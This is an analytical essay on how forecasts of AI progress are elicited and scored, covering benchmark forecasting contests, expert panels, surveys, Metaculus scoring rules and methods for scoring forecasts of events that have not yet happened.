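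The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree this century and, assuming it does, a median date of 2050. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the date by which experts expect such AI, without mentioning the panel's agreement or the assumption. The assumption alone makes the date several years earlier. An expert who gave all the median answers would put a 50% chance on agreement by 2050 and 75% by 2065, if the panel does agree this century. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 40% and 60%, so she would reach an overall 50% chance in about 2057.

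## A contest with a width limit, and forecasts made without one

In August 2021 a group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest from the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants forecast the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether systems recognize what happens in a video. The fourth benchmark, based on the image collection CIFAR-10, tests whether systems recognize pictures altered to cause errors.

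Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 over the four years. Steinhardt said professional forecasters typically earn money under a proper scoring rule, although dividing a fixed pool among entrants can weaken the rule's guarantee. With 60 to 70 entrants, the average payout was about $20 per question. It was lower for 2022 because the later years had larger prizes. If the organizers split the $3,000 for 2022 evenly across the contest's six questions (two were about computing power), the average entrant earned about $8 per question.

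The form accepted only some shapes of forecast, and on some questions it also capped the standard deviation. After the first results, Steinhardt acknowledged that the cap could have made the published intervals too narrow.

### Two misses out of four

| Benchmark | Group forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Altered CIFAR-10 images | 70.4% | 66.6% |
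| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the group's 90% intervals, far out in the upper tail. If all four intervals had been well calibrated and the outcomes unrelated, there would have been about a 5% chance of two or more misses and a 34% chance of at least one. So if the form caused the miss on MMLU, having one other miss is unremarkable, and only the size of the miss on MATH still needs explaining.

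The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The group expected it to rise by about 6 points in the first year, but it rose by 43. The group had forecast 52% for June 2025, so AI systems made almost four years of expected progress in less than one.

Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the record would have been about 7% and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A forecaster who understood the situation perfectly might therefore have entered a forecast with two peaks, one just above the existing record and one much higher. One reader of the results pointed out an earlier jump of this kind on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

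### What the width limit can explain

Eli Lifland, a contestant with a strong forecasting record, complained about the width limits in 2021, before anyone knew the results. He wrote that they seemed arbitrary, differed between questions and made both his own forecasts and the group's much too narrow. On one of the computing questions, he wanted to enter a lower center and a longer upper tail but couldn't find a way to do so.

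The limit may well have mattered on MMLU. A normal curve centered on the group's forecast of 57.1% needs a standard deviation of at least 6.3 points for its 90% interval to reach the actual result of 67.5%. In his notes from the time, Lifland asked why the limit for this question was so low. After the results came in, he estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the outcome if the form had had no limit, and he thought the same might be true of the group's interval. His forecasts were lower than the group's, so he would have needed a wider interval than the group to include the result.

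On MATH, though, a higher width limit would have helped little unless the form also accepted lopsided or two-humped forecasts. A normal curve centered on 12.7% would need a standard deviation of about 23 points to include 50.3% in its 90% interval, and it would then have 40% of its probability below the existing record. Lifland, who called his forecast quite poor, hadn't reached the limit anyway. He said he would probably have given high scores more weight on a form that let him add curves together, as Metaculus does, but was 90% sure that the actual score would still have been above his 95th percentile.

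The limit also can't easily explain why the medians were too low. If an entrant thought, as Karim did, that a large jump was possible but unlikely, they would have done best to enter a curve with a median that was, if anything, too high.

### Two forecasts made away from Hypermind

Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters he chose for their track record and interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. They received a high hourly rate and used Elicit, a tool that didn't limit the shape or width of a distribution. They still gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026, and AI reached that score in 2022. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8%, the best score by the start of 2025.

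Samotsvety's forecast was for 2026, so it can't show what probability the group would have given to 50.3% in 2022. That probability must have been lower than 25%, though, because a record can only rise.

Steinhardt also wrote in August 2021 that he was surprised the Hypermind forecasters expected 52% by 2025, and that he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. He was not filling in a contest form or competing for a prize. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI systems could do. So on this benchmark, people who faced no width limit also expected slow progress.

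### Several groups forecast 2023

For the next year, Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares the forecasts he registered in July 2022 with those from Metaculus, Hypermind and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) to debate and forecast threats to humanity. By June 2023, the highest scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

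| Forecasters | Date of forecast in 2022 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | July 17 | Result at his 41% quantile | Result at his 66% quantile |
| Metaculus users | July 17 | Similar to Steinhardt, slightly higher forecast | Similar to Steinhardt, slightly higher forecast |
| Hypermind entrants | Up to August 14 | Result inside a narrower forecast | Result far outside the forecast |
| XPT participants | Around July and October | Forecast only 2024 and 2030 | Forecast only 2024 and 2030 |

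Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT's experts, the XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind. Sarma and colleagues use these results to argue for tracking how well different types of forecaster are calibrated. They also write that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, with the true results far out in the upper tail of their forecasts. That describes 2022 much better than 2023, when both results fell well within the forecasts by Metaculus and Steinhardt.

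The ranking is also hard to read as a comparison of people. Hypermind's entrants had a month more to gather information than Steinhardt or the Metaculus users, which should have helped them. Steinhardt had also warned publicly that Hypermind's median of 72.5% on MMLU looked too low, because combining two existing methods would already give about 74.2%. In a comment on Steinhardt's article, a person who entered both the Hypermind contest and the XPT suggested that Hypermind's traders were perhaps less well informed, and that the current record, which the platform displayed, may have pulled uninformed entrants toward it. The commenter also remembered the width limit from the previous year's form and asked whether some forecasts for 2023 dated from 2021 and had never been updated. Any of these could have lowered the median on MMLU, but only the width limit would have narrowed the curve without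 anyone intending it.

Steinhardt thought Hypermind's MATH forecast was better than his own because it was narrower and still included the result. If the form caused that narrowness, the same restriction helped Hypermind on MATH and hurt it on the other question. Two questions are too few to show which effect is more typical.

*AI Forecasting Two Years In* also makes a comparison unrelated to forms, between casual opinions and registered forecasts. In 2022 Steinhardt believed, based on casual conversations, that AI researchers expected even less progress than the Hypermind entrants. A year later the experts in the XPT did better than the generalists. He suspects that people who register forecasts are more likely to be right, and that writing down a number for a small reward makes experts think harder.

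### The XPT's answers, once its questions closed

In 2023, Steinhardt could judge the XPT forecasts for 2024 only by comparing them with newer Metaculus forecasts. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH record would exceed the superforecasters' 95% quantile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU record would. For the experts' 95% quantiles, the chances were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. If the Metaculus forecasts were right, both groups had assigned too little probability to high scores.

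The outcomes are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to them. (QuALITY tests how well AI systems understand long texts.)

| What AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
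| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were closely related, since the same few generations of language models produced them. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' numbers about one in 500. In the opposite extreme, where the least likely outcome guaranteed the others, the chances would be 2.3% and 8.6%. The superforecasters look badly wrong even then, while the experts may have been somewhat too cautious or somewhat unlucky.

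A width limit can't explain these numbers, because participants gave quantiles. It also seems unlikely that the format pulled every forecast down, because the same groups overestimated green technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air per year in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions with known outcomes, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

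Information visibly changed forecasts within the tournament. In the first stage, many superforecasters hadn't taken account of Minerva, and they put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They gave much higher forecasts in the final stage, after they'd had time to learn of it. At least one participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning against underestimating progress.

### Ranges that people named themselves

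AI Digest's survey about 2025 covered a wider set of questions, and 421 people answered it. Respondents gave a median forecast for each question and could add an 80% interval. Epoch AI reports how often those intervals contained the result.

| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
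| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share they should have contained. That is surprising, because naming a range is the format that gave such overconfident answers in experiments. However, only 35% to 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful ones. Everyone was also forecasting the same five numbers. When a result lands close to most people's medians, even intervals that are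 too narrow will contain it. None of these benchmarks produced a surprise as large as MATH had in 2022, so the survey hardly tested how people handle the far tail. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, and the share of intervals may still refer to the older figure.)

The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement guessed about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards guessed about 10 points too high. Their combined median was within a point of the result.

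Respondents were also unusual in that half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts may therefore be a poor guide to what a typical researcher would have answered, but respondents who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about as well as the rest.

The revenue question had a distortion unrelated to width, an outdated starting figure. The survey displayed $4.7 billion, but its number for OpenAI was from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the displayed figure. If respondents reached their forecasts by multiplying that figure, the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which would remove some 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, when many respondents expected it to double or triple.

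Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Answering 50% each time would have earned a slightly better average Brier score than the medians did, 0.250 against 0.258. Yes-or-no questions have no width to limit, so no change to the form would prevent errors like these.

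### Five problems out of fifteen

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, doesn't limit the width of a forecast either. It asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. In late 2025 its experts forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark that draws on international contests. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, had found that the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools.

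The median expert expected a record score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The jump looks less dramatic in problems than in percentages. A reader commented that the hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points, and the forecast of 14% meant solving about two. When LEAP asked the question, no model had solved more than one, though together the models had solved three. GPT-5.2 later solved five.

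The question also counts the best score on any set of problems, even if later sets prove harder, and small tests produce high scores by chance. Suppose AI systems have a 15% chance of solving each problem. One system that tries 15 problems has a 6% chance of solving at least five. If ten systems each try independently, the chance that at least one does so is 47%. An expert who judged AI systems' abilities correctly could therefore have given a much too low forecast by forgetting that the question was about the best score. Real systems tend to solve the same problems, which makes the effect smaller.

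LEAP's forecast for FrontierMath had a similar outcome. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert forecast 75% on the benchmark's easier tiers by 2030, and only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. Within a year, AI systems had saturated even the harder Tier 4.

A form without a width limit can still fail to record how likely an expert thinks extreme outcomes are. Experts tell LEAP which score they think has a 25% chance of being exceeded, but not whether they think a much higher score has a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) explains that its analysts fit a beta or gamma curve to the three answers to produce a full distribution. The probability of a very large jump therefore depends on the curve they choose.

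### A solved problem that doesn't count yet

LEAP also asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven problems. The 277 experts who answered between August and September 2025 gave median probabilities of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

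A year later AI produced solutions to two of the problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026, that a group of 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The solution answers the problem as the institute wrote it, but Scientific American notes that it relies on an element that many experts leave out when they think of the problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's Claude, and independent checkers confirmed it the next day. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists the hypothesis as solved.

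The experts' 10% for 2027 may look far too low, but it will probably count as a success because the answer to the question as written will almost certainly be no. LEAP treats a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, and the institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require at least two years to pass after publication in a qualifying outlet. Even if that period had started for the Riemann hypothesis on the day the result was released, it would run until November 2028. The institute still lists both problems as "active".

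Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and one of LEAP's authors, noticed this rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that a "yes" by the end of 2027 would need a solution published by the end of 2025. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert's 10% looks too high for someone applying the rule strictly, so many experts had probably overlooked it or were answering a looser question. Others cited the rule as a reason for low numbers. The published median combines both groups' answers, so nobody can now tell what probability the typical expert gave to the mathematics itself.

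The rule also affects the forecast for 2030. A careful reader would have taken the question to be about solutions published by the end of 2028, about three years ahead rather than five. The two results of 2026 can still meet that deadline if journals publish them soon and mathematicians accept them. A forecast of 20% would then get a Brier score of 0.64, and Mayland's 40% would get 0.36. But acceptance can be slow. The institute awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem it lists as solved, in 2010, seven years after Grigori Perelman posted the last of his proofs.

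Experts also had to decide what "substantially assist" meant. LEAP required five specialists to agree that the AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI." Respondents with high forecasts tended to interpret the phrase broadly, while those with low forecasts tended to interpret it narrowly.

Other wordings drew very different forecasts. In Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which doesn't require AI to be involved, 182 forecasters put the chance at 58%. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI working on its own and a peer-reviewed proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. Since Alpöge guided Claude, and OpenAI's mathematicians directed their agents, it's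 unclear whether either 2026 result would satisfy that question, even after publication. All three questions concern the same few problems, but the forecasters differed too, so these gaps don't measure the effect of wording alone.

### Error without a width limit

One way to compare the benchmark and revenue forecasts is to divide the median predicted rise by the actual rise. A width limit has little effect on this ratio, so the ratio mainly shows how much of the error would remain if every form let forecasters make their forecasts as wide as they wanted.

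| Forecast | Limit on width? | Share of the actual rise that the median expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH in 2022 | Perhaps, but Lifland didn't reach it | 13% |
| Hypermind, MMLU in 2022 | Yes | 41% |
| AI Digest survey, five benchmarks in 2025 | No | 57% to 127% |
| AI Digest survey, revenue in 2025 | No | 44% |
| LEAP, LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | No | 27% at most |

The forecasts made without a width limit range from slightly too high to missing almost three quarters of the rise. The 2025 survey is the fairest sample, because AI Digest fixed its questions in advance and Epoch AI reported all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute highlighted LiveCodeBench Pro after the forecast had failed, so that example is a poor guide to the typical error. The rows also differ in year, subject and participants, so they don't show that a better question format produced the better results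 for 2025.

A form without a width limit does change how much probability a forecast leaves for a surprise. The XPT's experts gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, which is low but enough for a government to plan around. Superforecasters in the same tournament, who could have entered any quantiles they liked, gave 9.7%. Lifland estimated that a wider form had a good chance, though less than even, of preventing his 2022 miss on MMLU. None of the other misses covered here comes with such an estimate from the forecaster.

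## Question ranges, density limits and end dates on Metaculus

Metaculus gives every numerical question a range and sets a minimum and maximum density for forecasts within it, though it never imposed a width limit like Hypermind's. A forecast's score also depends on how long it stood.

### From a curve to a score

Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016) announced that users could spread probability over a range of values as well as answer yes-or-no questions. The input form first used normal curves. *Numerical question updates* describes a switch to logistic curves, whose heavier tails slightly reduce the penalty for a surprising result. An old Metaculus specification for programs that submit forecasts allowed standard deviations of up to 10, apparently measured in widths of the question's range, so the limit would have constrained few forecasters.

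Forecasters on Metaculus shape curves with sliders. They can combine up to four curves according to the site's forecasting guide, or five according to its general FAQ. Programs can instead submit a cumulative distribution function (CDF) as 201 numbers, which divide the range into 200 equal slots.

To score a forecast, Metaculus rescales the range so that it runs from 0 to 1. Ruth's question about a benchmark might have a range from 10, the current record, to 100. Her density of 3% per point between 20 and 30 then becomes 2.7, because the range is 90 points wide. The Baseline score compares the resulting log score with that of a flat forecast:

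50 × ln(density at the outcome / baseline density).

The baseline density is 1 if no result can fall outside the range, and 0.95 if results can fall beyond one end, because the flat forecast then puts 5% of its probability beyond that end. Ruth's honest report has an expected Baseline score of 14.7, close to the average of 13 on Metaculus's numerical and date questions up to November 2023.

The Baseline score depends on the question's range as well as the forecast. If the question's author doubled the range by adding values that everyone considers impossible, each forecaster's density would double and their score would rise by 35 points. Each forecaster's best report and the score differences between forecasters would stay the same. But a user who wants a high total score has a reason to look for questions with unnecessarily wide ranges.

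In 2023, Metaculus users disagreed about whether to replace this local score. Metaculus kept the score, which it had always used and considered a bit simpler. Its decision doesn't show that local scores produce better forecasts.

### A floor and a ceiling for the density

Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by adding a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, which makes −230 the worst possible Baseline score on a numerical question.

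If the platform simply adds 0.01 to whatever people enter, honest reporting is not quite the best policy. Write q for the density of Ruth's belief and p for the density she enters. The platform scores p + 0.01, which sums to 1.01 over the range instead of 1. Her expected log score is highest when the scored density is proportional to her belief, so she should aim for p + 0.01 = 1.01q and enter

p = 1.01q − 0.01.

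(Where this is negative, she would enter zero and adjust the rest slightly.) Her report is then a little sharper than her belief, which offsets the platform's flattening.

| Best score in a year | Ruth's belief | Her best report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 30% | 30.2% |
| Above 60 | 25% | 24.8% |
| Above 80 | 5% | 4.8% |
| Above 90 | 1% | 0.9% |

These adjustments would raise Ruth's expected score by 0.003 points, so she has no practical reason to make them. The distortion may also not exist. According to Metaculus's developer documentation, each of the 200 slots in a submitted forecast must hold at least 0.005% of the probability, so the forecast already includes the floor. In that case, Ruth gets her best expected score by entering what she believes, as long as her density never falls below 0.01.

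The floor has a larger effect on the far tail. On a question with a range from 0 to 100, every forecast must put at least 0.1% probability above 90. The floor distorts forecasts in the opposite direction from a width limit, since someone who believes a jump has a one in a million chance can't enter a probability that low.

The floor also limits the penalty for ignoring a scenario, but the penalty is still substantial. If Ruth kept only the compulsory minimum above 80 and moved the rest of her 5% into the range from 70 to 80, her expected Baseline score would fall by 6.3 points, or 43%.

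Where the compulsory 1% of probability goes depends on whether the question's scale is linear or logarithmic. Some questions have a logarithmic scale, according to skills.sh, a third-party guide to the platform's data. On a question about the longest task an AI system can complete, with a range from 1 to 10,000 minutes, the floor alone would put 0.9% of the probability above 1,000 minutes if the scale were linear. With a logarithmic scale, it would put 0.25% there and another 0.25% below 10 minutes.

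Metaculus caps density at about 35, although according to the developer documentation a single slot can hold up to 20% of the probability, which is a density of 40. At 35, a forecaster must spread her probability over at least 2.6 points on Ruth's question, or almost three years on a date question that spans a century. This limit hardly matters for most AI forecasts, but on a question with a very wide range it could stop someone with precise knowledge from expressing it.

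The ceiling only partly solves the issue of narrow spikes when a benchmark has few problems. With 41 scored problems, the possible results on FrontierMath Tier 4 are about 2.4 points apart. If the range runs from 0 to 100, each slot is half a point wide, so most slots contain no possible result. A program that fills only the slots with possible results gets almost five times the density at the outcome that a smooth curve would get for the same belief. This adds nearly 80 Baseline points, which would reward knowing which scores are possible more than understanding AI. Metaculus avoids this on what it calls discrete questions by scoring the probability of each possible value instead of a density.

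### A range that ends too early

Each end of a question's range can be open or closed. Forecasters can't put any probability beyond a closed end, which makes sense for a percentage that can't exceed 100. If an end is open, they must put at least 0.1% beyond it, according to the developer documentation.

Metaculus does not record how far beyond the end of the range a forecaster's out-of-range probability lies. If the result falls outside the range, the platform scores the forecast as if the question had been "Will the result be above the upper end?" Metaculus gives the example of a question about US core inflation in 2021 that had a range stopping at 6.5% and resolved as "above 6.5". Another question asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, and resolved as later than March 29, 2022.

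Suppose a question asks when general AI will arrive, with a range from the start of 2026 to the start of 2046. Ruth and Karim each spread 40% of their probability evenly across that range. Ruth spreads the other 60% evenly between 2046 and 2056, while Karim puts it on "never".

| | Ruth | Karim |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance by 2046 | 40% | 40% |
| Believed chance by 2056 | 100% | 40% |
| Median arrival date in the belief | Late 2047 | Never |
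| Median on Metaculus | After the start of 2046 | After the start of 2046 |
| Log score if general AI hasn't arrived by 2046 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

Two forecasters who disagree about whether general AI will ever exist can submit identical forecasts and receive identical scores, if one expects it after the question's range ends and the other expects it never to arrive. *Numerical question updates* acknowledges this, using a question about supersonic transport whose range ended in 2030. Any later date would earn the same points, so forecasters could treat "after 2030" as "never".

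An open end also causes problems when a forecaster has only one curve. At first, the platform calculated the probability beyond the end from the part of the curve that lay outside the range, so forecasters couldn't set it directly. Suppose someone thinks that current methods will either produce general AI soon or fail for good, and gives a 30% chance of arrival in the first decade of a 20-year range, 10% in the second and 60% beyond its end. To put 60% beyond the end, a single logistic curve must peak there, so its density rises throughout the range and the first decade gets at most 20%. A second curve would bring the forecast much closer to her belief.

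The author could extend the range to 2126, and Ruth's and Karim's forecasts would then differ. But each of the 200 slots would cover six months instead of about five weeks, and forecasters might have to wait until 2126 for a score.

### Scores that build up over time

A question about AI can stay open for years, and forecasters can change their answers at any time. Metaculus therefore averages each forecaster's score from the question's opening to its scheduled close, with a score of zero for any time before their first forecast. It does this to encourage updates, so that readers always have a current forecast.

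When an event can happen early, averaging scores over time can reward inflated forecasts, as it did at Good Judgment Open. Suppose a question asks whether an AI system will reach some milestone within two years and, for simplicity, that the milestone can arrive only at the end of a year. Ruth gives it a 20% chance of arriving in the first year and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance in the second. During the first year, her honest forecast for the question is 36%. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of that year, her forecast falls to 20%.

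Without a correction, the score is an average over the time that the question was actually open. If AI reaches the milestone in the first year, the first-year forecast counts for the whole score. Otherwise it counts for half. Ruth's first-year forecast therefore gets a weight of

0.20 × 1 + 0.16 × ½ = 0.28

for outcomes in which the answer is yes, and 0.64 × ½ = 0.32 for those in which it is no. Her best first-year report is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.32), or 47%, under any strictly proper rule.

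Metaculus scores the time after an early resolution as zero, so the first-year forecast always makes up half the score. The weight for yes falls to (0.20 + 0.16) × ½ = 0.18, and her best report is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.32) = 36%, which is the probability she actually believes.

| Ruth's first-year report | Expected Baseline score without the correction | Expected Baseline score with it |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (her belief) | 9.2 | 14.0 |
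| 47% | 11.3 | 12.3 |

The temptation to exaggerate is much greater when the early period is a small part of the question's duration. In an example from Metaculus, Alex has a 20% chance of losing a job this week and, if not, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. Without the correction, an honest forecast earns an average of 36 points, while forecasting 99% in the first week earns 68. With the correction, the honest forecast earns 56 points and the exaggerated one earns 48.

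For the same reason, Metaculus limits when a question can be closed retroactively. Question authors sometimes want to set the closing date just before the event happened, so that nobody loses points for an early resolution. Metaculus allows this only if the event's timing doesn't affect the outcome. Timing decides the outcome of a question such as "Will AI do this by 2030?", so the platform ignores any instruction to close it early.

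The correction preserves the incentive to forecast honestly but weakens it for people who expect early arrival. If a 20-year question resolves after two years, even a perfect forecaster gets only a tenth of the score that the same forecasts would have earned over the full period. Users complain that they get few points for being right.

Time-averaging also penalizes experts who answer only once. If Ruth enters 36% and never updates it, her forecast is too high in the second year only because a year has passed. Her expected score falls from 14.0 to 10.5, although her original judgment was just as good. Metaculus acknowledged that this makes judgment harder to measure, and suggested ranking people by the forecasts they held early in a question's life. It now has "spot" scores, which use only the forecast at a specified time. These are better suited to comparing AI experts who will answer a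 survey but won't spend years revising their numbers.

### Scoring an event that hasn't happened yet

Anyone evaluating AI forecasts in 2030 will find that many of the predicted milestones haven't happened. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* why it is a mistake to score only the forecasts of milestones that have. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, which has to evaluate forecasts of when a river will flood even if it doesn't flood within the forecast period.

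Researchers simulated forecasts of when 10,000 products would fail. One forecaster had the best information and used it correctly. Another had the same information but always expected failure too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When they scored only those products, the forecaster who was always too early got the better average CRPS, 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better). In the same way, a review that covers only the milestones AI has already reached will favor people who expected everything soon.

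A sound method has to include the cases in which nothing has happened. Taggart and colleagues fix a cut-off date, c, and treat all later dates as a single outcome, "not by c", in both the forecast and the result. They prove that any strictly proper rule, applied to forecasts shortened in this way, gives forecasters the best expected score only if they report honestly about the period before the cut-off. (Much of this follows from earlier work by de Punder and colleagues.) For CRPS, the calculation adds up the squared gaps only as far as c. The log score becomes

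ln f(t) if the event happens at a time t before c, and ln(1 − F(c)) if it doesn't.

With a six-month cut-off, the simulation ranked the two forecasters correctly, giving the accurate one a CRPS of 0.232 and the one who was always too early 0.275.

Metaculus scores a date question with an open upper end this way, apart from the limits on density. A range that ends too early therefore loses information, but it doesn't give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs about the years it covers.

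The method can also be used to score old forecasts of distant milestones. If three people in 2016 had given HLMI a 1%, 10% and 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, their log scores at that cut-off would be −0.01, −0.11 and −0.69. The 50% forecast looks poor, but the other two are almost level, and the person who said 10% could still turn out to be the best forecaster of the three.

The choice of cut-off can change the ranking when forecasts are imperfect. Another of the simulated forecasters had limited information but used it correctly, while a fifth had the best information but always expected failure too late. With a six-month cut-off, the fifth forecaster had the better (lower) CRPS, 0.380 against 0.440. With a 12-month cut-off, the fifth forecaster had the worse score, 0.943 against 0.920. A ranking of AI forecasters made in 2030 could similarly reverse by 2040, even if nobody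 had changed a forecast.

### Medians, early quantiles and expected dates

Many experts give only a date or two instead of a full distribution. Taggart and colleagues prove that quantiles can still be scored soundly when a question has a cut-off date. If Ruth's median is 2050 and the cut-off is 2030, the median of her shortened forecast is "not by 2030". The answer is the same whether the median is taken before or after the forecast is shortened.

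The usual penalty for a 10% quantile is 0.1 per year if the event comes later than the stated date, and 0.9 per year if it comes earlier. With a cut-off, dates after 2030 count as 2030. Suppose two experts forecast the same milestone, one giving 2027 for a 10% chance and 2047 for a 50% chance, and the other giving 2037 and 2116. (These are the dates in the combined 2023 survey forecasts for HLMI and FAOL.)

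| What happens | Penalty for a 10% date of 2027 | Penalty for a 10% date of 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| The milestone arrives in 2028 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| It hasn't arrived by 2030 | 0.3 | 0 |

The experts' medians would score the same in both cases, because both dates lie beyond the cut-off. Organizers who want feedback within a few years should therefore ask for early quantiles as well as medians. Comparing forecasters by their late quantiles takes a great deal of data. In the simulation with a six-month cut-off, two forecasters' 90% quantiles both lay beyond the cut-off about 97% of the time. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the two forecasters with 10,000 cases, but they could with 500,000.

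No scoring rule can do the same for an expected date, meaning the average of all possible dates weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ruth and Karim both give a milestone an 80% chance of arriving within 20 years, with every date in that period equally likely. If it doesn't arrive by then, Ruth thinks it will arrive exactly 25 years from now, and Karim thinks exactly 45. Ruth's expected wait is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 13 years, and Karim's is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 45 = 17 years.

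If the organizers score Ruth and Karim at a 20-year cut-off, the two give the same probability to every outcome that can affect their scores. The answer with the best expected score must therefore be the same for both, so it can't match both of their expected dates, 13 and 17 years. Their medians don't have this problem, because both are 12.5 years. Taggart and colleagues use a similar pair of forecasts to prove the general result, which applies here even though both expected dates fall before the cut-off.

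### "Never", and events after which nobody is paid

An expert who gives any chance, however small, that AI will never reach a milestone has no finite expected date for it, but she can still give quantiles. If she gives "never" a 30% chance, for example, she can name a date by which the probability reaches 50%, and her 90% date would be "never". Taggart and colleagues confirm that their method extends to such forecasts, because it groups "never" with the other outcomes after the cut-off.

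For the same reason, no score at a fixed date can reward someone for distinguishing "never" from "much later". Karim believes general AI will never arrive, and he could lose points for that belief only if the range extended to a date on which he and Ruth disagreed. A forecast of "never" is therefore an untested opinion, even if the forecaster has an excellent record on earlier dates.

The method also assumes that the organizers will be able to score every forecast at the cut-off, which may not be true for AI. Suppose Ruth gives a 40% chance that general AI will arrive by 2046 without disaster, a 10% chance that it will arrive by then and cause a catastrophe that leaves nobody to calculate scores or collect prizes, and a 50% chance that it won't arrive by then. As with annulled questions, her best report leaves out the outcome that nobody can score, so she would put the chance of arrival at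 40/90, or 44%, instead of 50%. If she still gave arrival a 50% chance but thought that half of all arrivals would end in catastrophe, her best report would be 25/75, or 33%.

The published forecast then makes general AI look less likely than Ruth believes, and the gap is widest for forecasters who think it most dangerous. If she also thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous than a late one, her best report loses more probability from the early years, so the forecast dates move later too. The opposite happened in the simulation when the researchers scored only the products that had failed. They left out the cases in which nothing had happened, and the scores favored early dates.

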